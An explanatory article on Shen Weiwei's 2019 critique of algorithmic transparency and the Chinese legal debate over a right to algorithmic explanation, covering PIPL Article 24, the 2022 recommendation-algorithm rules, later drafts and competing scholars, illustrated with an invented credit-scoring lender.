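# Shen Weiwei and the Chinese debate over a right to algorithmic explanation

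## What is a right to algorithmic explanation, and what does Chinese law provide?

Shen Weiwei is a Chinese legal scholar who works on constitutional law and the regulation of the internet and artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, where he directs a centre for legal studies on big data and AI. According to Kellogg College's profile *Dr Weiwei Shen*, he began his legal training at Tsinghua University and worked in international arbitration at an American law firm. He then took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute and two more law degrees, including a doctorate, at the University of Pennsylvania. His thesis was about regulating online infringement without too much harm to free speech. He has since written on cyber sovereignty, online courts and online cultural production, and his book *The Myth of Internet Regulation*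 came out in 2024.

In 2019 Shen argued that forcing companies to disclose their algorithms is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that the law should hold companies accountable for what their algorithms do. His argument is part of a wider dispute about automated decision-making, in which a computer program assesses a person from their data and decides something about them, such as whether to lend them money. One proposed remedy for people who receive an unfavorable decision is a right to algorithmic explanation, which would entitle them to learn how or why the program decided as it did. In 2021 China's legislature wrote a version of that right into the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL).

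### Four things a refused applicant might receive

"Transparency" and "explanation" can each refer to several different things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and be heard as arguing for another. An invented lender helps to keep them apart. It scores every applicant with one formula and lends to anyone who reaches 600:

Score = 400 + 10 × monthly income in thousand yuan + 20 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments

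An applicant earns 14,000 yuan a month, has held her job for four years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 400 + 140 + 80 − 40 = 580, so the lender turns her down.

The lender could give her the source code. This is close to what Shen calls algorithmic transparency in the narrow sense, a duty imposed in advance to disclose an algorithm's source code, input data and outputs. Here the code is one line of arithmetic, and she could recalculate the score herself if she also had the data. She would need the data because the code contains the number 40 but not the lender's record of a missed payment against her name. If the lender used a model with millions of learned parameters, the same disclosure would barely help her understand the score. Lawyers in this debate therefore distinguish disclosure from intelligibility, which is whether people can understand what is disclosed.

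The lender could also give her a general account of the model, explaining that it uses income, time in the job and repayment history, and that missed payments count against an applicant. This account would be accurate and the same for everybody, so the lender could publish it once on a website. But she would not learn from it whether she fell short by 20 points or by 200, or what decided the outcome.

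Reasons for the decision in her own case would be more useful. The lender might tell her that she scored 580 against a pass mark of 600, and that she would have scored 620 without the missed payment. It could also tell her that she would have scored exactly 600 and passed with an income of 16,000 yuan, or with one more year in her job. The first answer might lead her to check the payment record, the second to look for better pay, and the third to wait. A lender that has to give "reasons" therefore has some choice about which ones to give, and a lender that didn't want its records questioned could truthfully mention only her income.

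Finally, she might want a remedy. If she never missed a payment and the entry is a clerical error, she needs the lender to correct the record, score her again at 620 and make the loan, perhaps with compensation for the delay. Knowing the reasons would help her identify which record to dispute, but an auditor might find the error without anyone explaining anything to her. If she did miss the payment, she could receive an accurate explanation and still have no loan. The explanation also wouldn't settle whether 20 points for each year in a job is a fair weight, since it favours people with long, settled careers.

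A right to algorithmic explanation can mean a right to a general account of how, for example, a lender decides on applications, or a right to the reasons it refused a particular applicant. Source code and remedies are separate demands, although a statute may grant them as well.

### Article 24 and the provisions around it

The PIPL passed on August 20, 2021 and took effect on November 1. The binding text is the Chinese one, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), which the official gazette printed with the reports on the drafting. The law places its duties on the "personal information processor", defined as any organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to process personal information. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to automatically analyse and assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and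 to make decisions on that basis. The definition does not require machine learning, so it covers both a lender's one-line formula and the system that picks the next video in a feed.

Article 24, the provision on automated decision-making, has three paragraphs. The first requires a processor to ensure that its decision-making is transparent and that the results are fair and impartial. It also forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. The law does not define transparency, so the word could mean anything from a published summary to the code itself. The duty of fair results is separate, since a processor could meet or breach it whether or not anyone understood the algorithm. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the ban on price differences only three days before the vote, in a report of August 17, 2021. It did so after calls for a rule against what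 Chinese consumers call "big data swindling", the use of customer data to charge some people more than others.

Under the next paragraph, a processor that uses automated decision-making to push information or advertising to people must also offer an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The committee proposed this rule in April 2021, for the second draft. It lets a user switch personalisation off without receiving any explanation of how it worked.

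The closing paragraph contains the right to algorithmic explanation. When a processor uses automated means to make a decision that has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the person may ask the processor for an explanation and may refuse to let it decide solely by automated means. Translators differ over the key verb, *shuoming*, an ordinary Chinese term for giving an account of something. The official English version, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), uses "request clarification", while China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) uses "make explanations".

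The word "solely" qualifies the right to refuse, not the right to an explanation, so on the plain wording a lender could not avoid explaining just by having a clerk sign off on the score. The text does not list which effects count as major, although refusal of a loan is a natural candidate, and it sets neither a deadline nor a minimum content for the explanation. The lender might consider its general account enough, while the applicant insists on hearing about the 580 and the missed payment. Scholars and courts have been arguing ever since about how specific the explanation must be. The right to refuse also does not guarantee a different result, since the applicant can insist that a human take part, but that person may use the same formula and arrive at 580 again.

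Several other articles are relevant to her case. Under Article 48, anyone may ask a processor to explain its rules for handling personal information, without having to show a major effect. Companies publish these rules to say what data they collect, for what purpose and for how long, so an answer would be closer to a general account than to reasons. Oddly, the drafters used a fuller phrase here, *jieshi shuoming* ("explain and clarify"), than the *shuoming* they used in Article 24 for decisions about individuals. One extra word is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against reading a demanding standard into *shuoming* alone.

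Other articles of the law, passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, give the borrower remedies, though no article entitles her to the source code. Article 46 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected, including a clerical error. Under Article 50, the lender must provide a convenient procedure for such requests and give reasons if it rejects one, and she can then sue. The right to sue was added to the bill in a report dated August 19, the day before the law passed. Under Article 69, if the processing harmed her, the lender must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The court can base the amount on her loss or the lender's gain.

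All of these rules are ex post, meaning they apply after a decision or a harm. The PIPL also contains ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs. Under Article 55, a processor must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal information for automated decision-making. Article 56 requires the assessment to cover whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects people's rights and what the risks are, and whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to those risks. The processor must keep the report for at least three years. Article 54 also requires regular compliance audits. As China Justice Observer pointed out soon after the law passed, the text leaves unclear whether the assessments will ever be made public. Regulators can demand records in an investigation, but the refused applicant has no express right to read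 the assessments.

The Chinese authors often argue from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the individual decision, and European lawyers disputed for years whether a right to one existed. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a credit score, that people can demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. China's Article 24 includes the right to request an explanation in its operative text, without the GDPR's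 exceptions. A 2022 Chinese commentary, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both laws as attempts to protect people by giving them rights over data.

### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

Article 24 is one part of a regime that, according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024), developed gradually across many areas of law. The most detailed addition is the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated into English by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with three other departments. The provisions took effect on March 1, 2022, and cover algorithms that provide information to users by generating, personalising, ranking, filtering or dispatching it. These include news feeds, search engines and the systems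 that assign orders to delivery riders. A bank's credit score does not obviously fit, so the loan applicant would still depend on the PIPL.

The rules place a standing duty on the services they cover to give a general account of their algorithms. Under Article 16, a provider must tell users that it is using a recommendation algorithm and publish its basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Under Article 17, it must let users switch recommendations off and choose or delete the tags it has attached to them, and it must give an explanation where its algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Providers able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file more details with the regulator than they give users, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report.

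The changes between the draft and the final text did not all go in the same direction. Article 12 of the August 2021 draft, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives in English, stated that providers "shall" improve the transparency and understandability of their rules for search, ranking and display. Providers that failed to do so and then refused to correct the failure risked a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. In the final version, the regulators only "encouraged" providers to make these improvements and removed Article 12 from the list of provisions that carry penalties.

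The changes to the explanation clause were more mixed. The draft gave users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their interests the right to require the provider to explain and to improve or remedy the situation. The final text instead places a duty on the provider, and the user's belief no longer triggers it. It also replaces the promise of improvement or remedy with a general statement that the provider bears liability according to law. However, Toner and colleagues' translation shows that the regulators added the clause to the list of provisions with their own penalties, whereas the draft had left its enforcement to other laws. They also raised the fines, to between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The regulators therefore softened the general demand for transparency but gave the duty to explain somewhat firmer backing. Even the higher fine is trivial for a large platform,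 though the regulators can also order it to suspend information updates.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Chinese regulators have issued many measures since then but appear not to have changed the wording of Article 24. The 2022 rules also remain in force. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, treat them as current law. Most recent activity has concerned enforcement and rules about results. Detailed measures on the PIPL's compliance audits took effect in May 2025. That August, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025), the capital's regulator ordered major platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. Article 16 of the 2022 rules already required this general account. In January 2026 the national regulator issued a trial "negative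 list" of algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, online travel and similar services. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists unfair pricing, discriminatory allocation of orders and excessive delivery penalties among the problems the regulator wants to address.

Two drafts from the summer of 2026 could go further. In July the regulator published a revision of the general measures on internet services, adding a section on services that use AI. According to the summary in 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the revision would bar providers from forcing people to use such services or using algorithms to disrupt online opinion. The summary mentions no right to an explanation.

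The August draft is more relevant because it is meant to implement the PIPL for large processors, a category whose criteria include having 10 million people's data. 新京报's *《大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces its chapter on processing rules. Article 17 of the draft adds detail to the marketing paragraph of the PIPL's Article 24. It requires an off switch that people can find and understand, an end to using their data for personalisation once they press it, and a way to delete their tags. The chapter has no matching article for decisions with a major effect. Pan Helin, an expert quoted in 人民邮电报's *个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善* (2026), expects large banks to count as large processors. If the draft became law in this form, a bank that refused a customer a loan would have 15 working days to answer her if it declined to delete her data, and ordinarily 30 working days to transfer her data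 to another company. The chapter sets no time limit for explaining why the bank refused the loan.

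## Why does Shen Weiwei think transparency is the wrong foundation?

Shen made his case in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), which the Chinese journal *Global Law Review* published in 2019, nearly two years before the PIPL passed. He criticized an optimistic argument in recent Chinese legal scholarship: once a company discloses its algorithm, people can understand it, and once they understand it, they can solve the problems it causes. Shen disputes both steps and argues that disclosure itself is often not feasible. Despite the paper's title, he accepts that transparency can help other kinds of regulation in some settings, and denies only that it can be the general principle.

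### The narrow definition

Scholars use "algorithmic transparency" in different ways. Shen uses it narrowly, to mean a duty to disclose code, inputs and outputs in advance, because he thinks this is the core meaning that the different uses share. The American law professor Frank Pasquale, author of *The Black Box Society* (2015), uses the term more broadly, sometimes including audits and analysis of the algorithm. Shen admits that the broader concept explains more, but he rejects it because it blurs the line between transparency and other regulatory tools, which he expects to cause problems in both theory and practice.

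Shen prefers audit, among other tools, to transparency. Pasquale's definition of transparency includes audit, so by that definition Shen would be recommending a form of transparency. Shen also notes that Pasquale does not think disclosure solves every problem. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what the word "transparency" means.

Shen acknowledges that there is a case for disclosure. Liberal thinkers since Bentham and Mill have argued that openness helps citizens hold officials to account and know what is done in their name, and disclosing an algorithm could do something similar for the people it affects. It might even work better, because an expert can in principle read a program, while an official's private prejudice is hard to find. Interest in disclosure grew after the disputed American presidential election of 2000. Congress promoted electronic voting machines in a 2002 law,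 companies rushed to sell them, and voters began to ask how they could know that the machines had counted correctly. Shen thinks generalising from that example is a mistake.

### Conflicts with security, social order and private rights

Shen argues that national security will usually outweigh the reasons for disclosing an algorithm. One of his examples is an airport that uses a program to pick passengers for a stricter search. If the airport published the program because the public was worried about discrimination, terrorists could study it too, and either avoid whatever triggers a search or work out how many attempts they would need to get past it. He makes the same point about a missile that strays off course in an exercise and kills people. The public's demand for answers might be entirely reasonable, but the army still couldn't publish the guidance software.

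Transparency conflicts with social order mostly because people can game a system once they know its rules. When Google published the criteria behind PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, content farms, phishing sites and others tailored their pages to the criteria. They gained rankings they did not deserve, and ordinary users got worse results. Google responded by disclosing less and less and secretly changing the criteria it had already published. By Shen's account, keeping the algorithm a black box protected the quality of search results. Automated language tests have the same problem, because candidates who knew the scoring rules could tailor their writing to them.

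Private rights are the remaining obstacle to transparency. A credit or medical algorithm may involve sensitive personal data, and the company that built it may claim it as a trade secret. Shen remarks that financial firms often cite their customers' privacy to avoid disclosure, and also invoke patents, copyright and even trademarks. He sounds a little sceptical of the firms, but he still counts these rights as real limits.

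Shen accepts disclosure for voting machines, where none of these objections has much force. Voters can't change the result by learning how the machine adds up votes, but an exam candidate who knows how a program marks essays can write to suit it. Hackers might find the code useful, but he thinks technical safeguards and supervision can contain that risk.

These objections are strongest against publishing an algorithm to everyone. An airport could show its program to a court-appointed expert without showing it to terrorists. Shen considers this option only briefly, when he discusses a professional code that allows disclosure to qualified and authorised people. He replies that it would ease the conflicts without resolving all of them, which is fair but still leaves considerable scope for confidential inspection. The objections are also weaker when a borrower asks why the lender refused her.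 If the lender tells her that a missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, it reveals a little of its formula, and thousands of such answers might reveal most of it. But the answer doesn't expose anyone else's data, and if other applicants respond by paying their debts on time, the lender has no reason to object.

### From disclosed code to understanding

Shen argues that even when a company can safely disclose its algorithm, doing so often doesn't make the algorithm understandable. Most judges, jurors and officials cannot read code. They can bring in experts, but that costs money and carries some risk of distortion.

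Even experts can be unable to understand a complex algorithm. Engineers normally cope with a large program by dividing it into modules, explaining each one and combining the explanations. Shen points out that the modules may interact unpredictably, especially when separate programs call on one another over the internet, and that the method works badly unless the designers planned for it from the start. He also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, as evidence that even simple algorithms can be unknowable, which is a stretch. The theorem rules out a general procedure that correctly answers, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what the program computes. People can still understand a particular program, such as the lender's one-line formula.

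Machine learning is a more serious obstacle to transparency. In a traditional program the engineers write the rule, but a learning system derives its rule from data and may keep revising it, so the disclosed version is out of date by the time anyone reads it. Shen's examples include an advertising system that chooses what to show next based on whether the user clicked on the last item. He adds that such systems find statistical patterns, which fall well short of causation in the sense that matters for legal norms. He also cites AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie although its engineers were amateurs who could not have competed with either. Shen reasons that if the engineers had understood every move, they might have been world champions themselves.

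Constant change is an easier problem to deal with than opacity. A lender can save the version of the model it used for a decision, and many models don't change between scheduled updates. Shen himself makes an exception for a few tightly controlled systems that learn from labelled examples, as the usual credit-scoring methods do. A saved copy is no easier to understand, but people can learn something useful about one decision without the kind of understanding that AlphaGo's engineers lacked when they could not explain its play. The lender could rerun the refused application without the missed payment and see whether the result changes.

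A company can also disclose too much. Shen describes firms that hand investigators tens of thousands of documents to hide the few that matter, and he warns that they could bury the important parts of an algorithm in the same way. Pasquale had already described this tactic, which he called "obfuscation". This risk is a good argument against a duty to disclose everything, though a duty to give the main reasons briefly would be harder to abuse.

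Like Shen, other scholars separate disclosure from understanding. *Seeing without knowing*, an English-language article in *New Media & Society*, questions whether seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works, and sets out ten limits of the transparency ideal. In China, Ding Xiaodong's *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (2022) also criticises the mechanical use of disclosure, although Ding usually appears on the other side of the debate.

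### Failures that reading the code would not prevent

Heartbleed was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. Anyone could read the source code, yet by Shen's account nobody found the flaw for two years. Shen mentions in a footnote a saying among open-source programmers that no bug can hide if enough people are looking, and Heartbleed is a good reply to it. The flaw is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. But we can't conclude much from it about whether to disclose code, because it does not show that engineers would have found the flaw any sooner if the code had been secret.

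Some failures arise only when a program interacts with the outside world. A flight-control system responds to wind, weather and the angle of the aircraft, and Shen cites the two Boeing crashes as a case where transparency would not have been enough. People can also interfere with the process. A breathalyser with perfectly open software may still give a false reading because its sensor is worn or a bribed officer misuses it.

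Here Shen draws on "Accountable Algorithms", an American article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, which he and Xue Di had translated into Chinese earlier in 2019. Kroll and his co-authors observe that publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. A passenger pulled aside at an airport may still wonder whether an officer followed the rule or chose him on a whim.

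Shen's other illustration is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime within two years. It rated Eric Loomis a high risk. As Shen tells it, Loomis argued that however transparent COMPAS might be, he could still doubt whether the published rules had decided his own case. But Shen also cites the case earlier in the article to show how developers claim trade secrecy for their algorithms. If the developer kept the method secret, Loomis had no full set of published rules to check his score against, so the case is a poor example of Shen's point and better evidence of how hard it is to challenge a secret score.

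Shen lists four technical remedies proposed by Kroll and his co-authors in a footnote: software verification, cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and fair random selection. With a cryptographic commitment, an airport would publish a coded fingerprint of its selection rule in advance. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the rule, but it would no longer match if the airport later changed the rule. With a zero-knowledge proof, the airport could then prove that it had applied the committed rule to a particular passenger, again without revealing it. This would settle the passenger's doubt better than publishing the code. However, the airport would have to build these tools into its system before it searched anyone. Shen treats them as a preliminary step outside the scope of the article, so his alternative depends on some preparation in advance. He adds that ex post regulation may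 push companies to develop the tools.

### Accountability for results

The alternative is ex post regulation, above all algorithmic accountability, which makes companies answer for what their algorithms do. Shen's main argument for it comes from the economics of law: regulators tend to prefer prevention when it costs less than the harm. By this reasoning, a disclosure duty is worth having only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Shen thinks the cost is high and rising as deep learning spreads, while the share of harm that disclosure would prevent is uncertain. So even a very large potential harm, such as a plane crash, does not settle the matter for him. He argues that ex post regulation is cheaper because courts can skip technical details that may not be useful, and because conduct and consequences are usually clearer after the event.

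Shen concedes that he has not worked out the costs and benefits in detail, and whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on them. For example, if disclosure costs 5 million yuan and the harm is 20 million, preventing a tenth of the harm saves only 2 million and isn't worth it, but preventing three tenths saves 6 million and is. Shen also concentrates on one especially demanding ex ante rule. Testing before release, or an impact assessment like those the PIPL later required, might cost less and prevent more.

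His longest example is file-sharing software. It lets users copy files from one another's computers, and people quickly used it to pirate music and films. American courts responded by holding companies liable. At first the judges considered whether a service ran through a central server, as Napster did, and disclosing the algorithm could have helped them determine that. By the *Grokster* case of 2005, the US Supreme Court had set that distinction aside and was asking whether the companies were legally responsible for helping others to infringe copyright. Shen adds that cheap, convenient streaming also reduced piracy, and that this too had nothing to do with the details of the algorithm.

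Copyright is a favourable example for him, though, because a record company can find its own songs on a pirate service and know that it has been wronged. The refused borrower may never learn that a clerical error cost her the loan, and a passenger whom the airport singles out for his ethnicity sees only his own search. People who don't know they have been wronged rarely sue, so liability does little to deter those wrongs.

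If they do sue, they need evidence. Shen would handle discrimination at the airport through accountability after the event, but a court could hardly find discrimination without records of whom the program considered and whom it chose. Those records are inputs and outputs, which his own definition of transparency includes, so the difference between accountability and transparency here lies in who sees the records and when. *人工智能问责制的法理界定与优化路径* (2025) describes the same difficulty in later work on accountability. It finds that theory has not kept up with practical needs in tracing causes and assigning responsibility, and recommends combining explainable AI with legal rules.

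Judges can ease the problem by placing the burden on the company. According to 光明网's *北京互联网法院：平台用算法对用户给予处罚有误判风险* (2026), a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court said in November 2026 that a platform's penalty against a user may be revoked if the platform neither submits its grounds nor reasonably explains how its algorithm identifies and grades violations. The court is regulating after the event, as Shen recommends, but it also examines whether the platform can explain itself.

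### Essentialism, pragmatism and Dr Watson

Shen also has a more philosophical reason for preferring accountability, which he takes from a debate about robots between the American law professors Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin. On Shen's reading, Calo held that lawyers must first understand the technical character of robots and then regulate them accordingly. Balkin answered in the tradition of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wanted to understand law through its social effects. On this view, what matters is how people use a technology and how it shifts power between them, especially since people often use it in ways its makers never intended.

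Shen associates transparency with Calo's approach, which he calls essentialism, and accountability with Balkin's, which he calls pragmatism. He writes that lawyers should ask why an algorithm leads to discriminatory results, not how engineers wrote the source code. But the reason for those results may lie in the code or the training data. A pragmatist could also support disclosure wherever it works, as Shen does with voting machines. He does not want lawyers to ignore technology, and notes that liability under American law on children's online privacy led developers to improve child-protection software.

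He sums up the ranking by comparing accountability in algorithm regulation to Sherlock Holmes and transparency to Dr Watson, whose investigations sometimes help to solve a case but are not needed in every one.

The ranking is least convincing when the state makes the decision. Shen argues that the older justification for openness, restraining public power, does not fully apply to algorithms because private companies develop most of them. But the examples of the airport, the missile, the breathalyser and COMPAS all involve public authorities. Zhang Qingbo's (2025) article about government regulators in the same journal, *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, recommends disclosure, explanation and audit trails together.

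### Explanation as an ex post tool

Shen supports his ranking with a 2017 statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional body for computing. The statement contains seven principles, and Shen sorts them into ex ante and ex post:

| ACM principle | What it calls for | Shen's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Disclosing possible biases and harms | Partly ex ante |
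| Access and redress | Ways for affected people to question a decision and obtain a remedy | Ex post |
| Accountability | Responsibility for results, even if the organisation cannot explain them | Ex post |
| Explanation | Explaining the algorithm's steps and specific decisions | Ex post |
| Data provenance | Describing how training data was collected and what biases it may contain | Ex ante |
| Auditability | Records that regulators or outside auditors can check | Ex post |
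| Validation and testing | Regular tests, including for discrimination, with published results | Ex post |

Shen concludes that people who know algorithms well do not put disclosure at the centre of regulation. More important for the dispute over Article 24, he lists explanation among the ex post tools, alongside redress and audit. The ACM encourages but does not require organisations to explain specific decisions, which is close to what the refused borrower wants. Shen's article therefore does not reject an individual right to explanation, and its general argument is compatible with one.

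The sorting is imprecise in places, because a company can also test an algorithm before release and give reasons when it makes a decision. In *人工智能系统的规制* (2021), a Chinese translation of a 2018 article, the German lawyer Thomas Wischmeyer argues that systems should give reasons when they decide, because explanations afterwards can hardly provide enough transparency.

Shen also criticises some defenders of the right. In a footnote, he lists Zhang Endian's 2019 paper on the right to algorithmic explanation among works that make transparency the leading principle or expect too much of it. He is criticising their faith in transparency there, and does not examine an individual's claim to reasons as a separate proposal. Other scholars were already combining doubts about transparency with support for a right to explanation. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, an article on automated investment advice,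 agrees that algorithms should be secret by default and disclosed only in exceptional cases. But Xu still wants a brief account of an algorithm's logic, limits and risks, and includes a right to explanation among the alternatives to public disclosure.

Shen wrote before the PIPL existed, so he could not have been commenting on Article 24. The Oxford Law Faculty profile *Weiwei Shen*, which covers his later work and the 2024 book, includes no opinion of his on the provision. His 2019 argument would count against reading Article 24's undefined duty of transparency as a duty to publish code, but it doesn't support the claim that he opposes the borrower's right to ask why the lender turned her down.

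## What case do Zhang Linghan and Ding Xiaodong make for explanation?

Zhang Linghan teaches law at China University of Political Science and Law, where Shen also works, and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In 2018, a year before Shen's critique of transparency, she published *商业自动化决策的算法解释权研究*, an article on the right to algorithmic explanation in commercial decisions. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University of China, shares many of Shen's doubts about compulsory disclosure, but in 2022 he tried to rebuild the right to explanation on the basis of trust.

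### Decisions that nobody can correct

In the 2018 article, Zhang Linghan focuses on the people affected by algorithmic decisions. Xu summarises her argument in the 2019 article on automated investment advice and reports two images from it. People are in an "algorithmic prison" when flawed or biased programs shut them out of loans, insurance and rented housing. They face "algorithmic tyranny" when the program is also opaque and the organisation using it takes no questions, gives no explanation and offers no remedy. They can't find out the reason for the decision, so they have no chance to put it right.

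For example, suppose an insurer and a letting agency rely on the same record as the lender that refused the borrower. The clerical error in it could then bring her three refusals, and each company might take the other two as confirmation that she is a bad risk.

Someone in her position might understandably want a new right. She has no loan contract to sue on, because the lender refused to make one. To claim compensation for carelessness, she would have to say what the lender did wrong, which she doesn't know. Xu also records an argument that transparency is part of a consumer's right to know, but a right to know about the product one is buying fits awkwardly when the complaint is that the company won't sell.

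Xu lists the prison and the tyranny among the arguments for algorithmic transparency, which overstates what transparency can do. Publishing the code would end the opacity but not the rest of the tyranny. The borrower's complaint is mostly about explanation and redress, which Shen himself classes as ex post tools.

Zhang Linghan also took trade secrecy seriously. Xu quotes another of her 2018 articles, on the supervision of algorithms, in which she describes an algorithm as essentially intellectual property with the character of a trade secret. According to Xu, she also interprets recital 71 of the GDPR in that article as containing a right to explanation. The two positions are compatible because giving reasons for a single decision reveals little of the formula behind it.

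### Power as well as ignorance

Zhang Linghan turned to algorithmic power in a 2019 article whose title translates as "The Rise, Alienation and Legal Regulation of Algorithmic Power". Chinese legal scholars had only begun to discuss the idea the year before. Roughly, an organisation has algorithmic power when it runs a program that people depend on for work, credit or customers, and can therefore set terms they cannot realistically refuse.

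Food delivery is the best-known Chinese case. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) describes a 2020 magazine article that drew on the work of Chinese labour sociologists. The article showed that platforms' algorithms set riders' routes and delivery times in ways that exploited and endangered the riders. The public outcry led within a year to provisions on how algorithms schedule workers.

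An explanation would have helped those riders only a little. A rider can understand that the app allows 30 minutes for a delivery and docks his pay if he is late, and still have to choose between losing money and running a red light. He needs a longer deadline. So concern about power supports a right to explanation only where people are weak partly because of ignorance, as the borrower is. Elsewhere it supports direct limits on what the algorithm may do.

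*Algorithm Liability in Electronic Commerce Law and Its Improvement* applies similar reasoning to online shopping. China's E-Commerce Law made platforms responsible for how they design, deploy and use algorithms, and required them to offer non-personalised search results. The article supports these duties but describes them as limited in practice. It concludes that liability should above all correct the imbalance of power between platforms and their customers.

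The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms contain both limits on scheduling and a duty to explain. Sheehan finds that academics, journalists and companies all helped to shape the rules. However, their original purpose was to control online content, and officials seem to have added the users' rights along the way. The explanation clause therefore can't be credited simply to the scholars who had argued for one.

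Zhang Linghan's later work treats explanation as one of several aims in regulating algorithms. Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan (2024) wrote *算法技术的法律规制* for a joint research group of the Hangzhou Internet Court and Zhang's university. They want rules that make algorithms fairer, more transparent and easier to explain, but they also want lawmakers to weigh digital rights against industry growth, the public interest and legal order. They recommend governing algorithms according to the context in which people use them, which is also Ding's central idea.

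### Ding's objections to three standard remedies

Ding examines disclosure, individual data rights and anti-discrimination rules, and finds that each works badly if the law applies it mechanically. Like Shen, Ding warns that disclosure may be technically infeasible, tell people nothing useful, let users game the system or infringe intellectual property.

His criticism of data rights is more awkward for supporters of explanation, because a right to explanation is open to it too. He argues that individuals find data rights hard to exercise, and that big data and algorithms can't operate effectively if the rights are too strong. The refused borrower has to know that a program scored her, request an explanation, understand it and decide whether to challenge it. Many people would give up before the end. And if the lender had to write a detailed account for every applicant, including those who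 were only curious, it might go back to a cruder method of deciding.

Anti-discrimination rules face two problems. Some discrimination does not originate in the machine, and a program can't be neutral between people of different status. Suppose two applicants to the invented lender each earn 14,000 yuan a month and have never missed a payment. One has been in her job for six years and scores 400 + 140 + 120 = 660. The other left a similar job to look after a child, started her present one a year ago and scores 400 + 140 + 20 = 560, so the lender refuses her. The formula contains neither sex nor parenthood, but if women take most of the career breaks, it will turn down more women, and deleting "sex" from the database won't change that. The lender could reduce the weight on years in the job, but someone would first have to decide how much inequality is acceptable and how many more bad loans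 to accept to reduce it.

Ding traces all these difficulties to a neglect of context. Algorithms differ according to who uses them, whom or what they are applied to, and in which field, so he would develop "accountable algorithms" case by case. He keeps all three remedies and would write specific rules for each. This is sensible, but an appeal to context doesn't give lenders and judges a rule they can apply until somebody specifies which features of the context matter and what follows from them.

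### Fitting the right to its context

Zhang Xin (2019), in *算法解释权与算法治理路径研究*, had already proposed two such features for the right to explanation: the field in which an algorithm operates and how deeply it is embedded in social life. A credit score used to decide who can buy a home would therefore require a fuller explanation than a program that suggests songs. Zhang Xin supports the right because it respects people's autonomy, gives them a basis for exercising what American lawyers call technological due process (fair procedure in automated decisions), and stops companies from passing the costs of their algorithms' mistakes on to everyone else.

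Zhang Xin regards the GDPR's version of the right as limited and weakened, because its wording is vague and its scope too narrow, although other data rights and impact assessments reinforce it in practice. Zhang Xin thinks a Chinese version should specify the conditions for using the right and what the explanation must contain. Article 24 does little of this. Ben Zhaoqing (2024), in *算法解释权*, finds the structure of the right still vague and works through who may claim it, when, and what they should receive.

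A more recent proposal, Yang Jianxun's *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* (2026), addresses who may claim the right to an explanation. Yang divides algorithms by whether they operate in a public, private or mixed setting. In public settings, anyone whose basic rights suffer, directly or indirectly, from an automated decision could ask for an explanation. In private ones, the person would need a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker and a major effect on her interests. Platforms are mixed settings, where Yang would use the private-law test to identify who holds the right and let basic rights limit the platform's power. The private-law test could be a problem for the refused borrower, who has applied for a loan but never received one. Under Article 24 as written, only the effect of the decision matters, so a context-based theory might give her less than the statute does.

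Xu is more cautious than any of them and would keep algorithms secret by default. Xu makes exceptions for monopolies, because their users have no alternative, and for publicly funded algorithms that provide universal services, because taxpayers have a right to know. An algorithm suspected of discrimination may stay secret from the public, but not from a judge. Xu also worries that investment firms might copy a successful algorithm if they could see it, and then all buy and sell at the same time, a risk that Shen does not stress. Xu therefore wants officials who receive details of such algorithms to keep them strictly confidential.

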